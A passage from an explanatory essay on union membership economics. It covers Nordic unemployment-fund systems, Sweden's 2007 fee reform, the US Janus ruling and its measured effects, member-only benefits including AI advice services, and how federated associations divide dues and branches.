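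Norway and Sweden differ in more than unemployment insurance, since fewer private employers in Norway have signed a union contract. Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022), in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden*, found that about 60% of private employees belonged to a union in Norwegian firms with such a contract. A union presence at work may thus help recruit members, as the unemployment funds do in Sweden. But membership also affects which firms have contracts, since a Norwegian private-sector union generally needs to sign up at least 10% of the relevant workers before it can demand one.

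#### Sweden raises the price

In January 2007 a center-right government sharply raised the fees for the Swedish funds. It also abolished tax reductions worth 25% of union dues and 40% of fund fees. From July 2008 it tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among that fund's members, so blue-collar workers generally paid much more than white-collar workers. Lindellee and Berglund say that fees roughly tripled in 2007, but *New trajectories of unionization in the Nordic Ghent countries* (Høgedahl and Kongshøj, 2017) puts the average rise in contributions at about a third and the largest at 59%.

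Union density in Sweden fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Kjellberg (2011), in *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007*, calls this drop unprecedented in modern Swedish history. The unions lost 245,000 members, and the unemployment funds lost more than 460,000. Before the reform, density had been falling by less than a percentage point a year on average. At that pace, it would have fallen by less than two points over the two years instead of six.

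Later recessions also suggest that the price mattered. In the early 1990s, unemployment in Sweden rose from 2.4% to 10.2% and union density rose by four points, as one would expect if people join to insure themselves. When unemployment jumped in 2008 and 2009, density did not rise, because the fees now went up with unemployment. By the 2020 pandemic, the government had abolished that link and made benefits more generous, and density rose from 68% in 2019 to 70% in 2021. Even then, the union-linked funds gained 234,000 members in 2020 and the unions only 75,000, as many of the newcomers had realized they could get the insurance without joining the union.

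The government restored the fees to about their old level in 2014, but not all the members came back. Kjellberg reports that union density in 2023 was 68% overall, with white-collar workers at 73% and blue-collar workers at 58%, both down from 77% in 2006. An association that loses members to a price increase apparently cannot count on regaining them by reversing it, perhaps because fewer of their colleagues belong by then.

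#### White-collar unions add a second policy

Swedish white-collar unions limited their membership losses by selling supplementary *income insurance*. The ordinary unemployment funds replace 80% of a worker's wage, but only up to a ceiling, which for years lagged behind wages. The supplementary insurance covered earnings above the ceiling, and a worker had to belong to both the union and its fund to receive it.

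Unionen, the largest white-collar union in the private sector, grew by 192,500 members, or 48%, between 2008 and 2020. IF Metall, the main blue-collar union in manufacturing, lost 62,900 members, or 21%, and had no income insurance until July 2019. Manufacturing also lost blue-collar jobs, which explains part of the difference. But Unionen grew even though only 52% of its members had a union representative at work in 2019, compared with about 80% at IF Metall. The share of people in Unionen's fund who did not belong to the union fell from 26% in 2008 to around 10% in 2019.

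In July 2020 the government raised the ceiling on the ordinary insurance, which made the supplementary policy worth less. Unionen gained many members in the first half of that year but none in the second. The higher ceiling may not fully explain this change, because the first shock of the pandemic had also passed by then.

Low-paid workers had little use for income insurance, since their wages seldom reached the ceiling. In 2023, three-quarters of the members of the unemployment fund for hotel and restaurant workers did not belong to the union. The Building Workers' Union dropped its income insurance in 2010 because heavy job losses among its members during the financial crisis had made the policy much more expensive.

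#### Finland and Denmark let in rivals

Finnish employers wanted an unemployment fund that workers could join without joining a union, and in 1992 such a fund, YTK, opened to people in all occupations. It now has about 530,000 members, one in five Finnish employees, and a sister association sells them insurance and individual services. Union density fell from 79% in 1994 to 55% in 2021. *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System* uses data on individuals from the 1990s to explain the early part of this decline, when density fell by more than ten points in less than ten years. Changes in the labor force and the labor market explained about a quarter of that drop, and the independent fund appeared to be the main cause.

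In 2002, Denmark allowed funds that cover all occupations, and cheap "yellow" unions grew up around them. These unions offer a fund, insurance and individual help in disputes with an employer. They generally sign no industry-wide contracts and have no workplace representatives, so they avoid most of the cost of a traditional union. At the end of 2023 they had almost 387,000 members, about one in five of all Danish union members. Danish union density that year was 68% with them and 54% without them. As in the workers' pricing problem, the yellow unions sell the $200 service without the $600 campaign, and their members still benefit from the wages that the other unions negotiate.

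#### Other explanations

Union density has fallen in many countries that never had a Ghent system, so there must be other causes too. Industry's share of employment fell from about 25% to 20% in all three Nordic Ghent countries between 2000 and the mid-2010s, and service jobs are harder to organize. That may explain a decline common to all three, but not why Sweden lost so many members in two particular years or why Denmark's members moved to cheaper unions. Høgedahl and Kongshøj make a similar point about growing individualism, which is hard to measure and high across the region. They also acknowledge that their data cannot cleanly separate the effect of the reforms from other causes.

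Immigration directly accounts for only about four of the 19 percentage points of union density lost among Swedish blue-collar workers. The share of these workers born abroad rose from 16% in 2006 to 34% in 2023, and only 50% of those born abroad now belong to a union. But density among Swedish-born blue-collar workers also fell, from 77% to 62%.

In a comment published with Kjellberg's article, the economist Petri Böckerman considers the difference between generations the most important influence on the future. The Finnish study likewise found that people born after the early 1960s were less inclined to join a union. This difference may partly reflect the opening of YTK, because Finns born in the late 1960s were first choosing an unemployment fund at about that time, while their older colleagues already belonged to a union.

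Norway had no such reform, and its overall union density has stayed close to 50% since 2005. Yet density among its blue-collar workers fell by seven percentage points between 2001 and 2017, so a slow decline was likely in Sweden even without the reform. Prytz and Berglund (2023), in *Disruption of the Ghent effect*, found that the Swedish reform and changes in the workforce reinforced each other, and that workers in precarious jobs were the most exposed. Higher fees probably caused most of the sudden drop in Sweden and had the largest effect where membership was already weak.

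### Can an association keep AI advice for its members?

Advice was the Farm Bureau's first member benefit, and it is the benefit that AI makes cheapest to provide. The Workers Lab, an American organization that develops technology for labor groups, has built a chatbot that answers questions such as whether a worker qualifies for overtime pay. It serves workers inside and outside unions. According to Haro (2025), in *Doing Our Part to Fuel Organizing Right Now*, the chatbot tailors its answers to the worker's job, location and any union contract. Leaders of unions and other worker organizations can edit the answers and see on a dashboard which problems are coming up and whom they affect. Haro is describing his own organization's product and gives no figures on its use or accuracy.

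An association could put such a chatbot behind a login, but that would do little to reserve the benefit for members. Overtime law is public, and a general assistant can explain it. A union contract is usually available to everyone it covers, including nonmembers, and any of them can give a copy to another assistant. A worker who already subscribes to a general assistant can ask it about overtime at no extra charge, so the rival's price is zero rather than $20. The association's chatbot would then have to be worth more than $80 to that worker to cover both its cost and the $60 for the campaign.

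The association could reserve its own experience for members. Its files may show which supervisors back down after a first letter, what similar claims have settled for and how long they took. A general assistant would not have this information unless members passed it on. The ability to edit the assistant's answers is a more doubtful selling point. Haro presents it as a way to make them uniform and "pro-worker," but a worker deciding whether to file a claim needs to know if the claim is weak, so an assistant whose answers always favored the worker would soon be less useful than a neutral one.

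The association may do better to give its advice to nonmembers for free. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 workers have joined and the association serves the other 90,000 at $20 each, or $1.8 million a year. If each new member contributes $60 to the campaign, the free service pays for itself once it brings in 30,000 members, or one outsider in three, which would be hard to achieve. If each contributes $600, it needs only 3,000, or one in thirty. The real threshold is probably lower, because most outsiders would ask only a few questions a year, costing far less than $20. The association would also learn where workers have grievances, which would help its organizers. Workers would then join once they had an answer and wanted someone to act on it.

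### What outsiders still cannot get

Human representation is the obvious next benefit to consider. When Calmfors and colleagues gave Swedish union members a list of 18 possible reasons for joining, help in a dispute with the employer ranked first, ahead of income insurance and the unemployment fund. It was also the most common reason in a Norwegian survey. An AI assistant can prepare a worker for a meeting with management, but it cannot attend as someone the manager will have to deal with again. A union can limit representation to members where the law allows. Representation also takes people's time, so AI lowers its cost much less than it lowers the cost of advice. If preparation accounts for $150 of a $200 case and AI does it for $15, the case still costs $65.

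Insurance that pools members' risk is just as hard to copy with software alone. If the association pays $10,000 to any member who is laid off, and 2% of members lose their jobs in a normal year, claims cost $200 a member, or $20 million in all. AI can save only on the paperwork. But many members could lose their jobs at once, as the Swedish building workers did. If employers replaced 6% of the workforce with AI in the same year, claims would come to $60 million, which is three times what members had paid in and as much as the whole campaign was supposed to cost. An association that sells insurance against automation needs reserves or another insurer to cover such a year.

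AI can also make it easier for rivals to draw low-risk members out of an association's insurance pool. Suppose half the members have a 1% chance of losing their jobs and the other half a 3% chance. Insuring each member costs $100 in the first group and $300 in the second, and the association charges everyone $200. A rival that can tell the two groups apart could offer the safer workers a policy for $120, leaving the association with members who each cost it $300. Sweden introduced a similar link between price and risk by law when it tied fees to each fund's unemployment rate. Better predictions make it easier for any insurer to set prices by risk, and workers can now ask an AI assistant which policy is the better deal.

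Shared computing power is excludable because a processor running one member's work is not free for anybody else. But an association may not be able to make money from it. If members each spend $240 a year on AI and the association negotiates a 30% discount, each saves $72, enough to cover a $60 campaign contribution. A bank or phone company could offer its customers the same discount, though. Members might pay more for machines the association controls if these keep their questions about pay and grievances away from their employer and the companies that do business with it. They would be paying because they trust the association to keep those questions private, and one leak would end that trust.

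Companionship is harder to sell separately from membership, because no rival can supply a worker's friendships with the rest of the shift. Students in the Hong Kong experiments kept coming back to marches when people they knew came too. An association can reserve its dinners, sports teams and training evenings for members at little cost. AI could help arrange these events, but it may also draw workers away from them if they come to spend more of their evenings talking to an assistant. As with standing, the benefit is small until enough colleagues have joined.

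### Members who came only for the service

A benefit can bring in members without helping the campaign. Many customers of the Illinois insurance companies were not farmers, but they had to join the bureau to buy a policy. Olson noticed that the Farm Bureau seems to have grown fastest when, judging by polls and elections, farmers liked its policies least. He concluded that leaders who control a valuable service can pursue aims that members do not share, because members who disagree will stay for the service. Membership is then a poor measure of how many people support the cause, and a shrewd opponent will know this.

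If 100,000 people have joined for cheap insurance, the association has its $60 million but does not know whether any of them would strike. That may not matter much to a lobby that mostly needs money, but it matters a great deal to the workers, whose campaign may come to a strike.

Doing without such benefits does not work either. The National Farmers Organization tried it in the 1950s and 1960s, advertising that it insured farmers' incomes instead of their cars. It had great trouble recruiting members, and its attempts to raise prices by keeping farm products off the market failed. Olson said a lasting success without violence or other selective incentives would have counted against his theory.

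Strike pay avoids the difficulty, since members collect it only by taking part. It is also safe from competitors, because no ordinary insurer would sell a policy against strikes to the people who decide when to strike, and an AI company has no reason to offer one. Kjellberg lists unions' large funds for industrial action among the distinctive features of the Nordic countries. Before 1935, Swedish unions hesitated over state subsidies for unemployment insurance, partly because they would no longer be able to use the unemployment money to top up their strike funds. But strike pay is expensive, and AI doesn't make it cheaper. If the workers put their whole $60 million into a strike fund, it would pay each of them $100 a day for six days.

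## Requiring everyone who benefits to pay

Workers can still turn down a member-only benefit. Many unions have gone further and made payment a condition of the job. A closed shop is open only to union members. In a *union shop*, the employer can hire anyone, but new employees must join the union within a set period. Under an *agency fee* arrangement, workers covered by a union contract don't have to join the union, but they must pay toward the cost of bargaining for them. Employers often also deduct members' dues from their pay and send the money to the union. Deduction alone doesn't force anyone to pay, but members keep paying until they do something to stop.

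Olson thought compulsory membership did more than anything else to keep large national unions alive. A small local union could start without it and impose it later. Carters in New York City apparently had a closed shop as early as 1667, and the practice spread as unions grew. US union membership rose from 447,000 in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while strikes for union recognition rose from 140 a year to 748. By the early 1960s, about 95% of unionized American workers were under arrangements that made membership hard to avoid.

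The timing does not prove that compulsion caused the growth, since a labor shortage could have helped unions win both new members and union shops. Parts of Britain also had high union membership and few closed shops. But American workers wanted compulsion. From 1947 to 1951, US law allowed a union shop only if a majority of all the workers concerned voted for it, and unions won 97% of these votes. Voting this way could make sense even for a selfish worker. In the workers' campaign, someone who would never volunteer $600 for a return of 1.2 cents gains from a rule that makes everybody pay, because the expected return on their $600 is then $1,200.

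### The objection from freedom of association

Not every worker gains from such a rule. With a 60% chance of winning, anyone to whom victory is worth less than $1,000 loses by paying $600. That might be a worker who expects to lose their job because of the raise. Such a worker and a free rider both refuse to pay, so nobody can tell them apart by their refusal. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee who challenged his agency fee, insisted that he was not a free rider. He compared himself to a person "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage," according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules mandatory union dues violate free speech rights*.

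Other objectors care more about conscience than money. In an essay published by the Cato Institute, a California professor complains that an agency fee could have made him support a teachers' organization that backed Walter Mondale for president. To address this objection, the law limited the fees to the cost of bargaining. Opponents replied that bargaining with a government over public money is itself political.

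In June 2018 the US Supreme Court sided with Janus, holding that agency fees force public employees to pay for speech and that preventing free riding does not justify this. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan predicted that even people who love their union would stop paying once they saw they could keep its benefits anyway. If 15% of the 100,000 workers stopped, the rest would have to pay $706 each to raise the same $60 million, which might lead more of them to stop.

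The majority pointed out that unions already represented millions of public employees in places without agency fees (quoted in Education Week, 2018). This is a fair point, but national unions had long subsidized their branches in those places with dues from states that allowed the fees.

### What happened after the ruling

The ruling ended agency fees for public employees in 22 states at once. The other 28 already had *right-to-work laws*, which forbid making dues or fees a condition of employment. Researchers can therefore treat the ruling as a natural experiment. A state's own right-to-work law is a worse one, since the legislature may have passed it because unions there were already weak.

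The law professor Aaron Tang predicted that unions would lose between 15% and 71% of their members. In *On Unions, Resistance, and the Supreme Court* (2025), he admits that he was wrong and estimates that 2–3% quit. Other estimates of the losses exceed 20%, mostly because they count different things.

Bagchi (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus*, used payroll records from 17 state and 376 local governments. By 2021, the number of people paying a union was about 9% below its June 2018 level if every government counts equally, and about 15% below if governments are weighted by union membership. The figures differ because state governments, which tend to have the largest memberships, lost about 22% of their payers, while local governments lost about 10%. The weighted figure better estimates how many people stopped paying, but it depends heavily on the 17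 states, and its margin of error covers declines from roughly 8% to 22%.

Most of the people who stopped paying had never been members. *The Impact of Ending Mandatory Union Fees* (Bagchi 2026), a fuller paper, estimates the drop in payers at 8.9–13.4% across 400 jurisdictions and attributes at least three-quarters of it to agency fees that ended automatically. So at most about 3% of the original payers were members who chose to leave.

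The Mackinac Center, a think tank that had opposed agency fees in court, published a much larger figure in 2023. In *The Janus Effect*, Skorup reports that 22.2% of 3.3 million workers under union contracts were not paying dues through payroll in 2022, and describes them as having resigned. But some had never joined, and others paid by card or check. Tang points out that the center made the same calculation for 2015, when agency fees were still legal, and found that 80.0% paid members' dues through payroll, compared with 77.8% in 2022.

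Skorup also reports that the number of payers has fallen 17.5% since 2018. The starting figure, 3,108,670, is almost exactly the number of workers the contracts covered that year, so it must include those who paid only agency fees.

Tang's comparison does not show how many members left, because that estimate depends on how many fee payers there were beforehand. Empire Center figures imply that fee payers made up about 13% of New York state employees under union contracts in 2017. If that share was typical, about nine of Skorup's 22 points would come from people who had quit the union since the ruling or had started work and never joined.

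*Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (Lizzeri 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses a federal household survey from 2002 to 2025 to compare the affected states with 22 that had older right-to-work laws. Free riding, the share of workers under a union contract who do not belong to the union, hardly changed for five years and then rose by 3.05 percentage points. This is compatible with Bagchi's 15% because a worker who paid an agency fee in 2017 and nothing in 2019 disappears from the payroll count but counts as a nonmember in the survey in both years.

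| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagchi, conference poster | People paying through payroll, including fee payers | June 2018 | Down 15% weighted, 9% unweighted, by 2021 |
| Skorup | Workers under a contract who do not pay through payroll | Everyone under a contract | 22.2% in 2022 |
| Tang | Public employees nationwide who say they are members | 2017 | Down 2.8% by 2023 |
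| Lizzeri | Nonmembers as a share of workers under a contract | States with older right-to-work laws | Little change for five years, then up 3.05 points |

The late rise in free riding may be the most important of these results for an organizer. Existing members stayed, but the union had to persuade each new employee, who no longer faced a fee for refusing, to join. Such losses build up only as staff turn over. In Michigan, which passed a right-to-work law in 2012, the share of unionized state employees who declined membership rose from 7.2% in 2013 to 22.4% in 2020.

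The studies contradict each other on wages. Lizzeri finds that the pay of state and local employees fell by 2.97% relative to the comparison states. Bagchi (2026), in *The Workforce Consequences of Ending Mandatory Union Fees*, also compares affected states with right-to-work states and finds no change in earnings, even in the survey that Lizzeri used. The disagreement must therefore come from the choice of years, states or statistical controls, not from the data source.

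In Lizzeri's results, wages fell within a year of the ruling. They fell about as much for workers without a union contract as for those with one, and no more where unions stood to lose more revenue. Lizzeri concludes that governments held down pay because they expected unions to lose political influence. But something unrelated to the ruling could have slowed public pay growth in those states and produced the same pattern. Bagchi's result seems more reliable because it holds in several datasets. Bagchi also finds that part-time employment fell by 6.2–8.4%, so the result does not mean that the ruling had no effect on workers.

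### Why most members kept paying

Tang gives most of the credit to conversations between coworkers. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees counted more than a million such conversations. The Los Angeles teachers' union also relied on them and lost only 56 of its 34,000 members in the first year. These are the unions' own accounts of their successes, and they include no comparison with branches that did less. Several states also helped by giving unions new employees' contact details and time at orientation sessions.

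Quitting also took some effort, because dues kept coming out of members' pay until they asked for the deductions to stop. Some states let them stop only at certain times of year, according to the Manhattan Institute. In 2020 Michigan's civil service commission changed the default and began requiring state employees to opt in to the union every year. Within two years the share not paying rose from 22.4% to 31.5%, an increase of about nine points, when the earlier trend would have produced about four. The five-point difference suggests that about one worker in twenty had been paying mainly because stopping took effort, though the pandemic may have contributed.

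In 2025 many federal agencies stopped deducting union dues after President Trump ended bargaining rights across much of the government. The National Treasury Employees Union had received about 95% of its dues through these deductions. According to Government Executive's *NTEU sets deadline for its members to resume paying dues* (2026), only a small percentage of members in several IRS chapters signed up to pay the union directly. Besides inertia, members had less reason to pay because the IRS had ended the union's contract and the union had let them keep their benefits without paying for more than a year. The union then announced that members who had not signed up by September 5 would lose representation and any share in settlements from its lawsuits.

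The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) benefited from a default when a court restored its contract at the Department of Veterans Affairs. AFGE reports that more than 40,000 members whom the government had dropped were back in a single day. Its call center persuaded one in three of the lapsed members it reached to rejoin, and did best when the caller was a fellow worker. People who answer a call from their old union are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore it.

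#### Teachers, police and firefighters

Bagchi finds that union membership stayed fairly stable among teachers, police and firefighters but fell 13–18% among support staff. He attributes the difference to a stronger culture of union attachment in the first three occupations. Firefighters, for instance, depend on the same crew for years, and one who stops paying may have to explain why to the rest of the crew.

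These workers may also value the union's private benefits more. A teacher or police officer accused of misconduct could lose a career, so legal help is worth a lot to them. Support staff usually earn less, which makes the same dues harder to afford. The payroll data cannot separate these explanations, and part of the gap may not come from members quitting. If more support staff had been paying agency fees, the number of them paying the union would have fallen further even if no member left.

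### What a new association can do without compulsion

An association that cannot legally compel payment can still renew memberships automatically once workers have agreed to pay. It should not enroll and charge workers without their consent, and in the US public sector the Janus ruling forbids deducting money without it. If the Michigan estimate carried over to the 100,000 workers, asking them to sign up again every year would lose about 5,000 payers and $3 million a year.

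A good default works better than making it hard to leave. Limits on when members can quit invite lawsuits and keep people as members who would not join a strike. The US Federal Labor Relations Authority had proposed letting employees cancel their dues deductions only at yearly intervals, but it withdrew the proposal in March (FLRA, 2026).

The association also has to choose who collects the money. Payroll deduction is cheap and reliable, but the employer can stop it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Federal Union Contract Purge Draining Groups' Resources* reports that AFGE lost about $2.9 million per pay period when the government stopped deductions, and that the union cut its staff by nearly 60%. More than 150,000 members have since moved to direct payment, according to AFGE, but it had to persuade them while short of money. A new association would do better to collect from members' bank accounts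 from the start. AI can make this cheaper by following up on failed payments and reminding members to replace expired cards.

A contract that covers only members would go further, because it turns the raise into a private benefit. A worker has a selfish reason to join if paying $600 brings a 60% chance at $2,000 that nonmembers cannot get. The employer can remove that reason by giving nonmembers the same raise. This would cost $80 million for 40,000 nonmembers, but the employer might still consider it worthwhile if the association then collapsed. It could also prefer to hire nonmembers where the law allows. California schools had members-only negotiation before 1976, and neither the districts nor the teachers liked it, partly because teachers in the same district had terms that seemed unfairly different.

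In many places, US law requires a union that wins a majority to bargain for everyone. According to OnLabor, the Supreme Court suggested that unions could refuse to handle nonmembers' grievances or charge for doing so. Florida already let unions refuse, but Patrick Wright of the Mackinac Center found that only about 10% of its state employees under union contracts paid dues through payroll. In Nebraska, which lets unions charge nonmembers for legal help, the figure for state employees was about 15%. But membership is very high among Nebraska's teachers, who see legal help as a benefit of membership. Reserving representation for members seems to work best where workers think they may need it.

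### Would an AI agent cancel the dues?

Many members keep paying partly because they never review the payment, and a personal AI agent might review it every month. An AFGE leaflet (2025) describes direct payment as "just like paying for a gym membership," the kind of charge people would ask an agent to check. This is conjecture, since nobody appears to have tested whether such agents make union members quit.

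Suppose an agent's only instruction is to cancel anything that costs more than it brings in. It would value the member's effect on the campaign at 1.2 cents. If the member had a 2% chance each year of needing legal help worth $10,000, the agent would add $200 for that benefit. It would then cancel dues of $600, but keep paying if AI had cut them to $60. An agent told that its owner cared about the union might keep paying in either case, and it could also fill in the direct-payment form that many IRS employees never completed. The effect of agents would therefore depend on how many members pay out of inertia and how many have lapsed for the same reason.

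Opponents could use the same calculation. After the Janus ruling, anti-union groups used letters, canvassing and workplace visits to urge members to quit. These campaigns did not significantly reduce membership, according to a pro-union article published by the American Bar Association. AI would let a group send every member a personal estimate of what quitting would save them. A coworker's request to stay might still count for more, but members may find the estimate harder to dismiss when it comes from an assistant they chose.

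## Joining local branches into a federation

A coworker's request to pay dues is persuasive partly because the two people will see each other again. Most of the 100,000 workers will never meet, so if the association wants them to press one another to pay, it has to divide them into branches whose members know each other.

Olson counted friendship and respect among the selective incentives, because a group can welcome members who help and shun those who don't. He thought these incentives worked mainly in groups that meet face to face, because nobody can know everyone in a large group, and it seems pointless to shun someone whose shirking makes no noticeable difference. For example, he observed that farmers usually admire the most productive farmer in the district, even though that farmer does more than any neighbor to push down the price of their crop.

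Olson made an exception for the "federal" group, a large group made up of small ones. If the central organization provides a service the small groups want, they may use social pressure to get their own members to contribute to the common cause.

American unions began as small local groups, and viable national unions did not emerge until more than half a century later. Locals had reason to join forces because an employer who paid union wages could lose business to one who didn't, and strikebreakers could come from the next town. The Teamsters (2018), a union best known for its truck drivers, explain in the preamble to their constitution that independent locals founded the national union in 1903 because each local could help its members more by pooling resources with the others.

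### Why dividing the membership is not enough

Suppose the 100,000 workers form 1,000 branches of 100. A branch whose members each pay $600 gives the campaign $60,000, which raises the chance of winning by 0.6 × 100/100,000 = 0.0006. The increase is worth 0.0006 × $200 million = $120,000 to the whole workforce, but only 0.0006 × $2,000 × 100 = $120 to the branch's members. A branch that considered only its members' gain would keep its $60,000 and let the other 999 branches pay.

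A branch of n workers pays $600n and gets back $0.012n², so it breaks even at n = 50,000. That is half the workforce and far too many people to know one another.

Social pressure does not solve this problem, because it enforces whatever the branch wants. A close-knit branch might decide to spend the $60,000 on its own plant and disapprove of anyone who sent money elsewhere. The sociologist George Homans argued that civilization must keep some features of the small group, since small groups have outlasted every empire. Olson replied that a large group cannot succeed just by copying the methods of small ones, whose members have a much larger stake in the result.

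A coalition of branches would have the same problem. If 600 branches paid and the other 400 did not, each paying worker would spend $600 for a 36% chance of $2,000, which is worth $720 on average. The coalition would gain, but each branch in it would gain more by not paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that could gain by acting alone has its own collective action problem, and that its members may also resent outsiders who benefit without contributing.

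The center therefore has to offer each branch something it would lose by not paying. How the center charges also matters. The constitution of the Utility Workers Union of America requires each local to send the national union $32.47 a month for every member from whom it collects dues (UWUA, 2024). If a member stops paying, the local owes less, so the other members don't have to cover the national union's share of that member's dues.

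The center could instead bill each branch for every worker it covers and suspend its services if the branch doesn't pay in full. If one worker in a branch of 100 refused to pay, covering the shortfall would cost each of the others $600/99 = $6.06, compared with 1.2 cents under the original scheme. The others would also know who had refused and could talk to that worker.

| Workers per branch | Number of branches | Branch pays | Campaign gain to its own members | Extra bill for each colleague if one worker refuses |
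|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 8,300 | $7,200 | $1.73 | $54.55 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $60,000 | $120 | $6.06 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $600,000 | $12,000 | $0.60 |

A fixed bill is hard on a branch whose workers are poor or afraid to join. If half of them don't join, the rest owe $1,200 each, and the branch will probably collapse. A new branch might pay only for the members it has and move to a fixed bill once most of its workers have joined.

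### What happened to American federations

The fullest evidence on federations comes from American associations of the 19th and early 20th centuries. Many writers had described these as small groups that neighbors formed on their own. The political scientist Robert Putnam had also argued, from Italian evidence, that organizations started by outsiders often fail. *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) checked this account against two sets of records.

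Before the 1940s, 46 US membership associations, not counting churches and political parties, had at some time enrolled at least 1% of American men or women. Of these, 34 had representative bodies at the local, state and national levels, like the US government. Four others, including the American Federation of Labor, had several levels arranged differently. Two never developed a national center, and only six settled permanently on a national center that dealt directly with local groups.

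The founders of 28 of the 46 intended them to be national from the start, while only six combined existing local groups. In The American Prospect, the Harvard sociologist Theda Skocpol describes how one of the 46, the National Congress of Mothers, began as the idea of a young mother in Washington, DC. Prominent women built it by writing to their counterparts around the country, and it later became the PTA, the parent-teacher association. An organizer can thus set up the national organization first and use it to start local branches.

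Skocpol and colleagues then examined city directories, which listed local groups of all kinds. In 26 cities in about 1910, between 63% (Boston) and 94.5% (Rome, Georgia) of listed groups belonged to a regional or national federation. These figures include churches and unions. The directories also omitted some groups, presumably informal clubs more often than lodges with their own halls. Even so, purely local groups were clearly not the norm.

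#### Which groups survived

The researchers measured how long groups lasted by looking for them in the directories of eight small cities about every ten years from about 1890 to 1920. They counted a group as stable if it appeared in at least three directories in a row or in the last two. On average across the cities, 60% of the chapters of the largest federations were stable, compared with 30% of the chapters of smaller federations and 19% of purely local groups. Churches had the highest rate, at 79%.

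The gap between 60% and 19% exaggerates what a federation does for a branch. A federation counted as one of the "largest" only if it had enrolled 1% of men or women, which was unlikely if its chapters kept closing. The smaller federations are a fairer comparison. Their chapters did only 11 points better than local groups, and in two of the eight cities they did worse. Many smaller federations were insurance societies that turned out to be insolvent, so their chapters may have closed for reasons that had little to do with the federations' structure.

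Unions did not do well either. Only 24% were stable, although most belonged to a national body. The directories listed unions inconsistently, which lowers the figure, but some unions really did disappear, as in Leadville, Colorado, after they lost strikes. The workers' association is more like these unions than a social lodge, so it should not expect national affiliation to save a branch that has just lost a fight with the employer.

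National and state leaders could help a chapter through other kinds of trouble. In hard times, they might forgive part of what it owed them, and if its hall burned down, they asked other chapters for money. The Fraternal Order of Eagles had a program for strong chapters to support weak neighbors. Weak federations could do much less of this, which may explain why their chapters lasted only a little longer than independent groups.

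#### Why the form spread

Skocpol and colleagues give two main reasons why so many associations organized at the local, state and national levels. An association that wanted to change laws could press officials at all three levels at once. The Good Templars, who campaigned against alcohol, argued in 1881 that they needed all three because the liquor trade was organized that way. Many purely social groups adopted the form too. Their founders seem to have copied the US Constitution because everybody understood and respected it, and later founders copied the associations that had succeeded. The Civil War then gave a generation of Americans practice in assembling local volunteers into state and national bodies.

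Insofar as founders were copying, the popularity of the form does not show that it worked better than the alternatives. Studying only associations that became very large also cannot show how many others adopted three levels and stayed small or failed. The researchers added the directories because they knew such a sample would be biased. The directories show that federated groups were common and that chapters of the strongest federations lasted, but they cannot separate the effect of the structure from that of good leaders or a popular cause.

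### The Odd Fellows and two temperance movements

English workingmen brought the Odd Fellows, a brotherhood devoted to ritual and mutual aid, to American port cities. In England, national committees of notables coordinated the lodges. In the 1820s the Odd Fellows in Baltimore divided their organization into a local lodge, a Grand Lodge of Maryland and a Grand Lodge of the United States. Their leader then set out to persuade lodges in other states to join. Lodges that joined could form their own state bodies and send representatives to national meetings, and the Marylanders would have no authority over them.

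This was generous, but it also helped the founders. Lodges in New York City had their own ambitions, and the Baltimore lodge used its three-level structure to outmaneuver them. It became the founder of a national order by giving away control over other states.

A charter from the national body also let a lodge outlast the people who started it. In 1834 seven Odd Fellows passing through St. Louis, then a town of about 7,000, asked for permission to open a lodge. By the time it opened, all but one had left and others had to take their places. A year later it had 115 members. An association in warehouses or restaurants, where much of the staff leaves every year, also needs to be able to carry on without its founders.

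Two movements against alcohol lacked this balance between the center and the branches. The American Temperance Society gave its leaders so much control that it lost its popular following and became a publishing and lobbying organization. The Washingtonian movement of the 1840s had independent local groups, few rules, and no state or national governing bodies. It attracted great enthusiasm but could not sustain itself after the enthusiasm faded.

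Many temperance supporters moved on to the Sons of Temperance, founded in 1842, and the Good Templars, founded in 1851, both federations that lasted. But the Sons also offered lodge rituals and social benefits, and Olson would have given these much of the credit for its survival. With so few cases, we cannot tell how much the federated structure contributed. Still, the two failures correspond to things that AI makes easier. A central office can now produce campaign literature without any members, and a local group can start within days without a plan for its second year.

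### Choosing the size of a branch

Small branches make shirking more visible, but each one needs a treasurer, minutes, elections and somewhere to meet. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), a paper on how groups hand decisions to a center, notes that groups that become too small lose the economies of producing things together.

AI makes smaller branches more practical. Suppose bookkeeping, minutes and reports cost a branch $10,000 a year. That is $100 per member in a branch of 100 and about $833 in a branch of 12. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the branch of 12 pays about $42 per member, which its members might accept. They would still have to find someone willing to be treasurer, and a group of 12 has few candidates.

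A branch of 100 could get much of the same advantage by dividing into about eight work crews. The crews would apply social pressure, since their members see one another every day, and the branch would manage the money. Elections would also be more meaningful in the branch, where a disliked officer is more likely to have a rival.

The payment counts that help a work crew would help less across a whole association. Olson replied to a similar suggestion from the economist Jerome Rothenberg that he knew of no group that had done much to make contributions noticeable beyond improving information. A worker who learns that a stranger 500 miles away has not paid cannot pressure that person by withdrawing friendship.

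### Dividing the dues

A local union usually passes on part of its dues as a fixed sum per member, known as the *per capita*. According to the Association for Union Democracy's *Withholding dues*, this money goes to the national union, any wider federation and sometimes a regional body. The share that locals keep varies widely between unions. Teamster locals keep nearly 78% of dues. In 1979, *Article IX* of the constitution of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) set minimum dues of $8 a month, with $1 going to the local, $4.10 to the regional council and the rest to the national union.

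Locals account for about 72% of US union spending and national unions for 28%, according to Social Policy's *How to Scale-up Union Organizing* (2025). The AFL-CIO, the federation that many national unions belong to, accounts for almost none. Thousands of locals decide for themselves how to spend most of the money, so even ambitious national leaders have little to put into organizing new workplaces.

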